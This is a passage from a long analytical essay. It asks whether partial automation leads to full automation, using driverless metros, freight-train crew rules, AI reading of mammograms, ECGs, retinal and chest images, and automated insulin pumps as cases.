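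Automatic driving can even postpone the move to driverless trains. TfL's business case for that move was significantly weaker where trains and signalling were partway through their working lives, because London would have to replace or modify equipment it had recently bought. A line that has just upgraded to automatic driving with an operator may therefore wait decades for its next good opportunity to go driverless.

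Later estimates were higher. *The cost of driverless tube trains* (CyclingSid, 2025), a forum post that relays figures from the mayor, puts the cost at £10 billion for the Central line, £4.4 billion for the Bakerloo and £4.9 billion for the Piccadilly, on top of trains already on order. However, the post also says that TfL considered some conversions good value for money in a report. Even those conversions may not happen if the city can't find the money.

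As prime minister, Boris Johnson, Khan's predecessor as mayor, gave a different reason for wanting driverless trains. Bull quotes him in 2020 as urging London not to be "the prisoners of the unions any more". But a railway without drivers still depends on its controllers, technicians and station staff. In the blog post *What is GoA?*, CLondoner92 (2026) says strikes completely shut down the driverless Docklands Light Railway in November 2023 and September 2025. These strikes weaken the idea that one round of automation removes a workforce's power to resist the next.

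Public fear doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle either. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on a self-driving Tube train, especially with a member of staff on board.

### Starting without a driver

Other cities began with full automation. Lille, in northern France, opened a driverless metro in 1983, only 15 years after automatic driving began on the Victoria line. With no drivers to pay, it could afford to run short trains every minute or so. Dubai opened its driverless metro in 2009. According to Railway PRO's *Study*, the authorities in Riyadh built six driverless lines in a single phase, with 176 km of track and 85 stations, and the network carried more than 200 million passengers between December 2024 and March 2026.

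None of these systems had ever run with drivers. Their builders could plan straight platforms, matching trains, and tunnels with walkways from the start, so they avoided most of the work that made London's conversion expensive. They also had no drivers to retrain or negotiate with.

New lines are not always driverless. London's Elizabeth line, which opened in 2022, has platform doors and automatic driving in its central tunnels. According to London Reconnections, the chairman of the company that built the line said there was no technical reason trains could not run unattended in the tunnels. But the same trains continue onto the national railway, where they need drivers, so there would be little point in removing the driver for the middle of the journey.

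### Taking the driver out of an old line

Existing lines can be converted to driverless operation, as Paris and Nuremberg have shown. Line 1 in Paris opened in 1900. Its operator, RATP, began the conversion in 2007, began running driverless trains alongside staffed ones in November 2011, and finished in December 2012. Hawkins reports that the investment was expected to pay for itself in 15 years. Line 1 was easier to convert than London's deep lines would be because its tunnels are shallow and wide enough for two tracks, its stations are close together, and most of its platforms are straight.

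RATP then converted Line 4, where trains already drove themselves with an operator in the cab, to driverless operation. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP's international subsidiary, RATP Dev, says that work began in 2016 and that driverless and staffed trains shared the line from September 2022 to December 2023. The proportion of planned rush-hour service that ran rose from 91 to 102 per cent, because the line could add trains at short notice. Intrusions onto the track fell to zero in 2024, but RATP Dev credits the new platform doors, which a metro company could install while keeping its drivers.

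Line 4 clearly moved from supervised automation to autonomous operation, but the most important experience may have come from other lines. RATP had run the new Line 14 without drivers since 1998 and had converted Line 1 before it began work on Line 4. By then it knew how to control driverless trains, reassure passengers and reorganise its staff. Without that experience, automatic driving on Line 4 would have closely resembled automatic driving in London.

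Nuremberg's conversion also began with a new line. The U3 opened in 2008 without drivers and shared part of its route with the existing U2, so for more than a year driverless trains ran among trains with drivers. The city then removed the drivers from the U2, finishing at the start of 2010. It used track sensors and did not have to fit platform doors throughout the line.

Large networks can absorb the drivers who lose their posts. RATP Dev describes transferring them to other lines or to supervisory, maintenance or customer service jobs, or helping them move towards retirement, and recommends showing staff these options before the project starts. This is a company's advice to potential customers, not an independent study of what happened to the drivers. London might not have needed many transfers. London Reconnections pointed out that extra services and new extensions were increasing the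 demand for drivers, so automating one line would mainly have avoided hiring more.

### New construction and conversion

Estimates of the length of fully automated metro differ. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports a study by UITP and the consultants Roland Berger that found 1,686 km in 2023, or 9 per cent of all metro. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) gives 2,279 km and 11 per cent for the same year. The counts probably use different definitions of a metro, since UITP's larger figure includes monorails and some light rail. Comparing RATP Dev's figure of more than 2,300 km in 2026 with the 1,686 km therefore doesn't show how much has opened since 2023, though Riyadh alone has added 176 km.

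The long-term growth is clear in either case. UITP's larger series starts at 205 km in 2000, when 13 cities had a fully automated line. By 2023, 60 cities had one.

Conversions account for very little of the 2,279 km of driverless line. Line 1 and Line 4 in Paris and the U2 in Nuremberg total about 44 km, or roughly 2 per cent. Even if other conversions, such as Lyon's Line B, tripled that total, more than nine-tenths of the driverless network would be new construction. In 2019, UITP forecast that conversions, all of them in Europe, would make up under 7 per cent of the driverless length added by 2028.

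Most driverless lines, then, were driverless from the start and never went through a stage of automatic driving with an operator. In the terms used for A and B above, the chance of full automation without the partial stage is high for a city that builds a new metro. Refusing to allow automatic driving with an operator in the cab would not have kept driverless trains out of Dubai or Riyadh.

The partial stage may still have had an influence, because suppliers also learn from their earlier products. UITP reported that by 2018 five Chinese companies sold signalling for automatic trains with drivers, and that a driverless line in Beijing, opened in December 2017, had shown that Chinese suppliers could also provide full automation. Dozens more driverless Chinese lines were due to follow. The lines with drivers gave these companies customers and experience, which probably made the driverless lines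 cheaper or quicker to build. Lille introduced driverless trains without such a long period of partial automation, so this experience was useful but not essential.

Comparing new lines with old ones is also a poor way to tell whether automatic driving makes an old line more likely to lose its drivers, since the tunnels, platforms and staff differ too. A fairer test would compare old lines of similar design with and without automatic driving, but so few old lines have gone driverless that the test would be weak. Bull counted four conversions by 2021, against more than 100 metro systems that opened before 2000.

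More lines may soon convert to driverless operation. UITP estimated that more than 140 metro lines from the 1970s and 1980s were nearing the age when they need major replacement, which is when conversion is cheapest. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* cites UITP's view that a well-timed project can recover its cost within a decade. Community of Metros' *Research* mentions a project on Madrid's Line 6. According to CLondoner92, the Glasgow Subway, which opened in 1896, expected to begin unattended operation in late 2026 but planned to keep some staff present.

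The industry's forecasts deserve some caution. In 2019 UITP expected about 2,000 km of new driverless metro within five years, but by its own later figures the total grew by about 1,250 km between 2018 and 2023. From the end of 2020 to the end of 2023, the world's metros grew by about 3,160 km and the fully automated part by about 1,000 km, so roughly two-thirds of the added length still had staff on the trains. RATP Dev nonetheless now calls driverless operation increasingly the normal choice for new metros. Some of the staffed length was extensions to older lines, whose trains already had cabs, so the driverless share of entirely new lines was probably higher than one-third.

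### Ore trains and open railways

Unlike metros, most railways do not run on closed tracks. A main-line train may meet a car on a level crossing, a fallen tree, a cow or a maintenance crew, and it shares the route with trains of different lengths and speeds. Platform doors would solve only a small part of this problem.

The mining company Rio Tinto has automated a railway outdoors, but under unusually favourable conditions. Its trains carry iron ore across the Pilbara, a thinly populated region of Western Australia, on about 1,700 km of track that the company controls. In July 2018 a train delivered about 28,000 tonnes of ore after a 280 km journey with nobody on board. Staff in Perth, about 1,500 km away, monitor the trains, and the level crossings have cameras and other sensors. The trains no longer have to stop to change drivers, and the company no longer has to drive crews long distances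 to meet them.

Rio Tinto did use a supervised stage. In 2017 its trains began running in automatic mode with a driver on board, which let engineers find faults before they removed the driver. This clearly helped bring about the next stage. But the company had approved the driverless project in 2012 and adopted supervised running to test it, so opponents of driverless trains would have had to object to the project, not to the test. Unlike the Victoria line's operators, whose job was permanent, Rio Tinto's drivers were there to help prove that the trains could run without them.

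Engineers in Europe are trying to automate railways that they cannot close off. Hamburg introduced automatic trains on part of its suburban network in 2021. Drivers stay in the cab during passenger service, but the trains can turn round at the end of the line without them. To run passenger services without drivers, trains have to recognise hazards that a driver would see. Researchers are combining cameras, radar and laser scanners with machine-learning software, which learns from examples to recognise objects. The German project safe.trAIn has worked on how to prove that such software is safe enough for driverless regional trains, and the European Union's R2DATO project is developing and demonstrating automation up to GoA4.

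Part of the difficulty is getting evidence that obstacle detection works reliably. Engineers can test whether conventional software applies the brakes at a given speed and distance, but nobody can list everything that might appear on a railway line, or be sure that a system that has recognised people in thousands of pictures will recognise the next person in fog. A train also needs several hundred metres or more to stop, so its sensors have to identify small objects far away, and it must not stop for every plastic bag. A driver in the cab helps developers collect examples of these cases, so supervised automation could contribute more to driverless main-line trains than it did to metros.

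### American crews after automatic braking

In the United States, the argument is about whether freight trains need a second person in the cab. In 2008, a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people after an engineer who had been sending text messages passed a red signal. Congress then ordered railroads to install positive train control, which brakes a train automatically if it is about to pass a stop signal, go too fast or enter a section where people are working. The railroads finished installing it at the end of 2020.

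Positive train control corresponds roughly to the protection layer on a metro and does not drive the train. A freight train usually still has an engineer who drives and a conductor who handles paperwork, switches and inspections. Large railroads have argued that automatic braking makes it unnecessary to have the conductor in the cab, and that conductors could instead travel by road and serve several trains. This fits Volokh's point about costs, since the railroads had to buy the equipment for safety reasons and could then use it to support a smaller crew.

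The unions reply that braking was only part of the conductor's job. If a train more than a mile long breaks apart or blocks a level crossing, one person can stay with the locomotive while the other walks back to deal with it. The unions also cite the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where a train carrying crude oil rolled into the town after its only crew member had left it for the night. The crash killed 47 people. It is imperfect evidence for their case, because the immediate failure was setting too few brakes on a parked train, a mistake that two people can also make.

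The US regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, proposed a two-person crew rule in 2016 but withdrew it in 2019, saying that it lacked evidence that smaller crews were less safe. A federal court overturned the withdrawal in 2021. In April 2024 the agency adopted a rule that generally requires two crew members, with exceptions and a procedure for railroads to request approval for a smaller crew. Railroads challenged the rule in court.

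Throughout this dispute, the regulator had little direct evidence comparing one-person and two-person crews, much like the presidential task force that compared airline crews in 1981. In 2019 the regulator treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to impose a rule, and in 2024 it made railroads justify a smaller crew. Automatic braking gave the railroads a better argument in both periods but did not settle which side had to prove its case.

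## Has software that reads medical tests moved from second opinion to sole reader?

Programmers began writing software to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity, around 1960. The software finds each heartbeat, measures the height, width and spacing of its waves, and applies rules to produce a diagnosis, which it prints at the top of the page. Almost every modern hospital ECG machine does this within seconds, but a doctor is still supposed to confirm the result.

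Software that reads ECGs was close to expert level by 1991. That year, Jos Willems and colleagues compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on 1,220 ECGs from patients whose condition was known from other tests. The typical program was right in 69.7 per cent of cases and the typical cardiologist in 76.3 per cent, but the best programs almost matched the best cardiologists. Even so, American heart associations recommended in 2007 that a physician review every computer reading.

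One reason the software remains a second opinion is that it is less reliable on abnormal heart rhythms, where errors matter most. In a 2007 study of 2,112 ECGs, Atman Shah and Stanley Rubin found that it correctly identified a normal rhythm 95 per cent of the time, but an abnormal one only 53.5 per cent of the time. Another reason is that removing the doctor would save little. A specialist can check most tracings in under a minute, and American insurers pay for the physician's interpretation. As with automatic driving on the Tube, the advisory version already provides most of the benefit. Even so, the software can have more influence in practice than its advisory role suggests, since a junior doctor at night may act on the printout hours before a cardiologist sees it.

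### Computer-aided detection

Software had more to offer in mammography, the X-ray examination of the breast. Radiologists read thousands of images, fewer than one in a hundred of which shows a cancer, and they miss some of those cancers. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammograms. The radiologist read the image first, then looked at the spots the software had marked as suspicious, and decided whether to call the woman back.

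At a clinic in Texas, Freer and Ulissey (2001) read 12,860 mammograms before and after seeing the software's marks, which raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, was paying extra for CAD by 2002. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, radiologists used it on 74 per cent of mammograms in 2008.

Larger studies of ordinary practice did not find the same benefit. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) followed 222,135 women at 43 American clinics from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the clinics installed CAD during that period.

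| Result at the clinics that installed CAD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists caught (sensitivity) | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The fall in specificity was statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity was not. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. Critics objected that the clinics were still learning to use CAD and that the equipment was old. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) answered much of that objection by studying digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when CAD was familiar. Their study covered 323,973 women and 271 radiologists. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* gives their results as 85.3 per cent sensitivity with CAD and 87.3 per cent without, and 91.6 per cent specificity with CAD and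 91.4 per cent without.

Neither study assigned clinics to CAD at random, so clinics that bought it may have differed in other ways. Lehman and colleagues partly addressed this by separately analyzing 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD. These radiologists missed more cancers when they used it, possibly because some paid less attention to areas the software left unmarked.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) spread to most American mammograms within ten years and then gained no further authority. The prediction that widely used advisory software will go on to make the decisions itself was wrong in this case, probably mainly because of CAD's poor results.

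Good results might not have been enough to remove the second reader either. In 2008 the British radiologist Fiona Gilbert and colleagues published a trial with 31,057 women. For about 28,000 of them, two people read each mammogram, as is normal in Britain, and another person read it separately with CAD. Two readers found 199 of the 227 cancers in this group, and one reader with CAD found 198. The single reader recalled 3.9 per cent of the women, compared with 3.4 per cent for two readers. The British screening programme kept its second reader. Gilbert is now jointly leading a much larger trial of a similar approach with newer software.

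### The MASAI trial

Engineers train the newer software on hundreds of thousands of past mammograms with known outcomes. It gives each new examination a risk score as well as marking suspicious areas. The strongest evidence on its use comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022.

In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, the software sorted the examinations by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, all with the software's marks available. The software thus determined how many radiologists read each examination, which CAD had never done, but it made no recall decisions.

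ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports 61,248 readings with the software and 109,692 without it, a cut of 44 per cent. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists also found more cancers with the software, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it.

Finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily an improvement, because some might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported these after two years of follow-up. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer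 aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was too small to establish the 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers that news reports described. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if it was no more than 20 per cent worse, and it passed fairly narrowly. One reader with AI can therefore replace two readers for most women without much risk of a large increase in missed cancers, but whether it reduces them is still uncertain.

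Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, but doctors found 420 in the group screened with AI and 355 in the other. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, and only 11 fewer turned up later. Chance may explain some of the remaining difference of 65. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier, and others may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused problems. The next rounds of screening should help to distinguish between these explanations.

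MASAI also used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, but software can behave differently in a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of a Google system in the British health service. On 115,973 old mammograms, the software caught more cancers than the first human reader. When the researchers ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, its scores shifted enough that they had to reset the threshold.

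### Who still reads the images

Hospitals began using AI before MASAI's final results were available. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started, and quotes the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, as saying there is "a rather low bar to get started" because the software plugs into existing computer systems. At least one radiologist reads every image in all the arrangements in the table, except in one half of a Spanish experiment.

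| Place | What the software does | Radiologists who read each image |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Sorts images by risk and marks suspicious areas | One if low-risk, two if high-risk |
| Copenhagen region | Counts as first reader of low-risk images | One if low-risk, two otherwise |
| Capio Sankt Göran Hospital, Stockholm | Replaces one of the two readers | One |
| PRAIM study, Germany | Supports the readers | Two |
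| EDITH trial, England | Looks for areas that people may miss | At least one |
| AITIC trial, Spain | Labels low-risk images normal | None if low-risk, but two others read every image in parallel |

The German study was the largest of the finished studies. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that it covered 463,094 women and that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. The comparison is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists could choose when to use the software.

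England's EDITH trial, which Gilbert jointly leads, began in November 2026. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reported that two radiologists now read each mammogram in Britain, and that one may be enough for some mammograms if the trial succeeds. The health service will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the present method.

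A shortage of radiologists is driving much of this. In Stockholm, radiologists had been working evenings and weekends to clear a backlog before the hospital replaced one reader with AI in June 2023. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists welcomed EDITH in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. A railway can usually hire and train another driver in about a year, while a radiologist takes many years to train, so hospitals have a stronger reason than railways to hand work to software, even if it saves no money.

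### Could software clear low-risk images alone?

No national or regional breast screening programme appears to let software clear a mammogram without any radiologist looking at it. Researchers are studying the possibility, and much of the evidence comes from programmes that kept one radiologist.

The Copenhagen region's programme is the most informative. Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*, describes how her team first simulated AI screening on the past mammograms of 114,421 women. If AI had read every image alone, with its threshold set to catch as many cancers as the radiologists had, it would have wrongly recalled 5,825 women, compared with the radiologists' 2,107. The team also simulated a mixed scheme in which AI alone cleared the lowest-risk women and recalled the highest-risk ones, while two radiologists read the rest.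 This scheme would have caught 69.7 per cent of cancers, against the radiologists' 70.8 per cent, and cut false alarms by a quarter.

The programme then adopted a more cautious scheme than the mixed one it had simulated. From November 2021, AI counted as the first reader of low-risk images that scored below 36 on a scale of 1 to 100. Less than six months later, in May 2022, the programme extended this to the whole low-risk group. In both stages, a radiologist still read each of these images and made the final decision. No woman was recalled by the software alone.

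That change is a good example of a small step that few outsiders would notice, because only the threshold changed while the software, the hospital and the wording of the rule stayed the same. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, points out that the operator, by choosing this threshold, sets how much work is saved, so the saving is not a property of the technology. A programme that has promised to keep two readers for "high-risk" images can reduce the number of those images by changing the definition of "high-risk".

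By the end of 2022, AI had been the first reader of 53,438 of the programme's 79,270 screenings. The radiologists who also read those images recalled 215 of the women, 14 of whom had cancer. All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. Unlike the software, the radiologists could compare the two images.

Vejborg estimates that one full diagnostic examination takes as much work as 30 to 50 readings, so the 53,438 readings took about as much work as 1,100 to 1,800 examinations. If AI had cleared those images alone, the 14 women whose cancers were found in these readings would have been diagnosed later, 201 women would have been spared a false alarm, and the radiologists would have had much more time for women with symptoms. People could accept all of these numbers and still disagree about whether to keep the radiologist. Engineers might also try to avoid the choice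 by giving the software the earlier images, which would weaken the case for keeping the radiologist.

The Spanish trial tested the next step, in which AI labelled low-risk examinations normal with no human reading and two radiologists read the others with its help. A team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot screened 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024 and reported the results in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). Every examination also had separate readings by the standard method, so no woman depended on the software. The new method cut radiologists' work by 63.6 per cent and raised cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also recalled more women, 5.5 per cent instead of 4.8 per cent, and failed the test the researchers had set for recalls. Allegretto (2026), in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports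 that the researchers called for studies of the legal and safety questions before anyone leaves images unread.

In Stockholm, the earlier stage does seem to be leading towards the next. Nicholls's *One AI, one radiologist* describes a trial at Capio Sankt Göran in which 55,581 women had their mammograms assessed in several ways at once.

| Method | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,629 | 250 |
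| One radiologist and AI | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 861 | 246 |

The hospital adopted the second method. According to Karin Dembrower, who leads the department's doctors, the radiologist remains "the lead and the decision maker", but attention is now shifting to the third. AI alone found almost as many cancers with about half the recalls. It did not work entirely alone, since radiologists discussed any flagged image before recalling the woman. That discussion probably explains much of the difference from Copenhagen's simulation, in which AI alone produced far more false alarms.

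The trial that justified replacing one reader also supplied the first evidence for replacing both, which is the clearest sign in breast screening that one step makes the next more likely. But that evidence came from the research, not the change in practice, because the hospital would have had the same figures for AI alone if it had kept both radiologists after the trial. Several people in the field have also used the successful results to argue for going no further. MASAI's first author, Jessie Gommers, said that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI" because at least one radiologist had read every image. People can therefore use the same trial to support either position, depending on whether they focus on AI's performance or the radiologist's involvement.

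### A laboratory machine that did become a sole reader

American laboratories that screen for cervical cancer let software clear some slides alone in the 1990s, which breast screening has not done. A technician examines a smear of cells under a microscope and passes abnormal slides to a doctor. In 1995 the FDA approved AutoPap, a machine that rechecked slides after technicians had called them normal. In 1998 it approved the machine to examine slides first and clear up to a quarter of them without human review.

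AutoPap went from second opinion to sole reader in three years, but only for the quarter of slides that looked safest. Its use as a second opinion probably helped, because laboratories and the FDA could see how the machine ranked slides that people had also read. Its promotion to sole reader did not lead to laboratories without technicians. People still read the other three-quarters of slides, rival machines that guided technicians to the important parts of a slide sold well, and tests for the virus that causes most cervical cancer later reduced the need to read slides.

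### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can cause blindness by damaging the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Early treatment usually prevents blindness, so people with diabetes should have their eyes examined regularly, but many never see an eye specialist. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens for this damage. It was the first AI device in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. The device is now called LumineticsCore and its maker Digital Diagnostics.

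A staff member at an ordinary doctor's surgery photographs both eyes. The software checks that the pictures are good enough, then recommends either seeing an eye specialist, because it has detected more than mild disease, or being tested again in 12 months. It is authorised only for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the disease, and it originally worked with only one model of camera. It does not look for glaucoma or other eye conditions.

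The FDA wanted evidence from the places where the device would be used. Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of eye photography had four hours of training. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software caught 87.2 per cent of those with more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the others. Both figures exceeded the targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent that the company and the FDA had agreed in advance.

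IDx-DR had no advisory stage in American clinics. One would have made little sense, because advice is useful only to someone who can judge it, and a family doctor usually can't tell from a photograph whether the software has made a mistake. An unconscious pilot likewise can't check what Garmin Autoland is doing. Without IDx-DR, patients would also more often get no examination than an expert one. In a trial with 164 young people, Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) found that everyone offered the AI test on the spot completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22 per cent of those referred to a specialist.

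Authorisation did not lead to rapid adoption. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a database of American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found 15,097 claims for autonomous eye screening, in a country where about 38 million people have diabetes. The database is incomplete, and the billing code dates only from 2021, but even ten times as many claims would cover only a small share of those people. Clinics have to buy a camera, find staff time and recover the cost from a modest fee. Scotland, which has a national eye screening programme, had fewer of these obstacles. Since the early 2010s, its programme has used older software to clear images that show no disease, and people grade the rest.

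### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist. It signs off an image only if it finds no abnormality with high confidence, and it sends every other image to a radiologist. This narrow task limits the harm from errors, because a radiologist still reads any normal image wrongly flagged as abnormal, and the company can set the confidence threshold so that the software rarely passes an abnormal image as normal.

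Oxipit already sold software that helped radiologists write chest X-ray reports. It also ran ChestLink under supervision for more than a year before certification, and said the system processed over 500,000 images in that time. The supervised year was a test of a product intended to be autonomous, like Rio Tinto's year of running automatic trains with drivers on board, so an opponent who waited for a long advisory stage would have missed the decision.

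How much work such a system can save depends on where it is used. Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on the chest X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It caught 99.1 per cent of the abnormal images, far more than the original radiologists' reports had. But it could clear only 120 images, or 7.8 per cent of the total, in a setting where most patients have something wrong with their chests. A 2026 review, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, found that such programs could clear 42.3 per cent of images on average, and 54.8 per cent in a study of more than half a million real cases. Average sensitivity was 97.8 per cent.

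These figures measure what the software could do, and most come from studies in which a radiologist read the images anyway. There is no public count of the hospitals that let ChestLink sign reports alone. European hospitals generally do not bill for it under its own code, so there is no insurance record of its use comparable to the American one.

### What the advisory generation passed on

CAD contributed some people and ideas to the newer mammography software. Nico Karssemeijer, who helped found the company behind Transpara, the system used in Copenhagen and in the Spanish trial, had worked on CAD since mammograms were on film. Gilbert's trial in 2008 had already tested whether one person with a computer could replace two people. But the new software learned from the digital archives that hospitals built for ordinary work, with methods that spread from general image recognition after 2012.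 It does not depend on CAD's programs, which relied on features that engineers had designed by hand. Similar software would probably exist even if the FDA had refused CAD in 1998.

Payment encouraged adoption of the first generation of software more than the second. Medicare's extra fee gave American clinics a reason to buy CAD whether or not it helped patients. By 2018 Medicare had included that fee in its standard payment for a mammogram, so clinics receive nothing extra for using better software, and some charge women directly. Autonomous eye screening got its own billing code independently of CAD's. In Sweden and Denmark, public programmes that use the newer software save the cost of a second reading. The United States mostly never had that cost, because one radiologist normally reads each mammogram there. The newer software has therefore changed practice most in Europe, where CAD had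 been less common. If long use of an advisory system were the main preparation for the next step, the United States should have moved first.

Radiologists' disappointment with CAD is harder to measure. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* cites a survey in which radiologists had a higher opinion of a second reading by a colleague than of a single reading with CAD. Dembrower's colleagues in Stockholm were also sceptical at first. CAD's failure may also have improved the later evidence. CAD had spread on the basis of small studies that counted cancers found, while MASAI's researchers waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. In Schraub's account of sticky slopes, a disappointing first step can block a second, but in mammography it may have delayed the second step and made it safer.

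Autonomous devices are still a very small part of the market. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices passed 1,200 entries in July 2025, and about three-quarters were for radiology. The list does not show whether a clinician has to review each result, so it provides no official count of devices that work alone. The best-known autonomous diagnostic devices are LumineticsCore and two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, all of which screen for diabetic retinopathy. Most other devices on the list measure, mark or sort images for a person who makes the diagnosis, although sorting can delay the reading of images placed low in a long queue.

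## Have machines that treat patients moved from warning to acting?

Insulin pumps have gone from sounding alarms to choosing many doses themselves, in small steps that a charity and the manufacturers had largely planned in advance. When software reads a scan, it produces a report and somebody else decides on the treatment, but a machine that gives a drug or an electric shock can kill a patient within minutes if it is wrong.

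People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. Too little insulin keeps glucose high, which over the years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Too much can lower glucose within an hour to a level that causes confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. The right dose depends on food, exercise and illness, so patients have to make dosing decisions many times a day, and they can't make them while asleep.

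### From an alarm to an automatic pump

Automatic dosing is older than the home glucose sensor. In the 1970s hospitals could buy the Biostator, a bedside machine that drew blood continuously, measured its glucose and infused insulin to match. It was too big to wear and needed a tube in a vein. A home version required a small sensor. The FDA approved one in 1999, but it only recorded a few days of glucose readings for a doctor to review afterwards. By 2006 patients could buy sensors that displayed a reading every few minutes and sounded an alarm.

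The table shows what followed in the United States. "Time in range" is the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months.

| Stage | US approval | Main trial | What the patient still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor with display and alarms | By 2006 | 322 people; HbA1c fell by about 0.5 points more than in the comparison group, but only in those aged 25 and over | Chose and gave every dose, after a finger-prick test |
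| Pump that stops insulin when glucose is low (MiniMed 530G) | September 2013 | 247 people, three months; 32% fewer low-glucose events at night | Chose every dose |
| Pump that adjusts background insulin (MiniMed 670G) | September 2016 | 124 people, three months, no comparison group; time in range rose from 66.7% to 72.2% | Counted carbohydrates, announced meals, approved corrections, calibrated the sensor |
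| Pump that also gives correction doses (Control-IQ) | December 2019 | 168 people, six months; time in range rose from 61% to 71%, and stayed at 59% in the comparison group | Counted carbohydrates and announced meals |
| Pump that needs only a rough meal size (iLet) | May 2023 | 326 people, 13 weeks; HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3%, and stayed at 7.7% in the comparison group | Told the pump whether a meal was usual, larger or smaller |

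The diabetes charity JDRF funded the trial of the alarms. Teenagers and young adults gained little, and they wore the sensor less often than older adults did. A warning helps only if somebody notices it and responds, and many people sleep through alarms. These limits help explain why the next stage attracted so much interest.

Stopping insulin delivery was the most cautious way to let the pump act on its own. Two hours without insulin usually raises glucose by a tolerable amount, while an unneeded dose can be fatal. The 530G therefore stopped delivery for up to two hours when glucose read low, unless the patient overrode it. Richard Bergenstal and colleagues (2013) found that average glucose did not get worse. Nobody in the trial developed ketoacidosis, the dangerous build-up of acid that a longer lack of insulin can cause. The comparison group had four severe episodes of low glucose, and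 the group whose pumps could stop had none.

The 670G was the first of these pumps that could increase insulin as well as stop it, and it recalculated the background dose every five minutes. The FDA approved it three months before the agency first allowed patients to choose a dose from a sensor reading without a finger-prick, and that permission was for a rival company's sensor. For a short time, a machine could act on a reading that a patient was supposed to double-check. A bad reading was less dangerous when the pump acted on it, because the pump gave tiny amounts within fixed limits and could correct itself five minutes later. A patient who trusts one bad reading may inject several hours' worth of insulin at once.

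Rayhan Lal and colleagues (2019) followed about 80 early users of the 670G at a Stanford clinic, and about a third had stopped using its automatic mode within a year. The pump often needed calibration and dropped back to manual control. Later systems needed less input from patients, which made them easier to live with and also left patients with fewer decisions.

A Dutch system, the Inreda AP, needs no information about meals. It gives insulin to lower glucose and glucagon to raise it. It gained European certification in 2020. In a one-year study of about 80 adults, which had no comparison group, the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range rose from 55.5 to 80.3 per cent.

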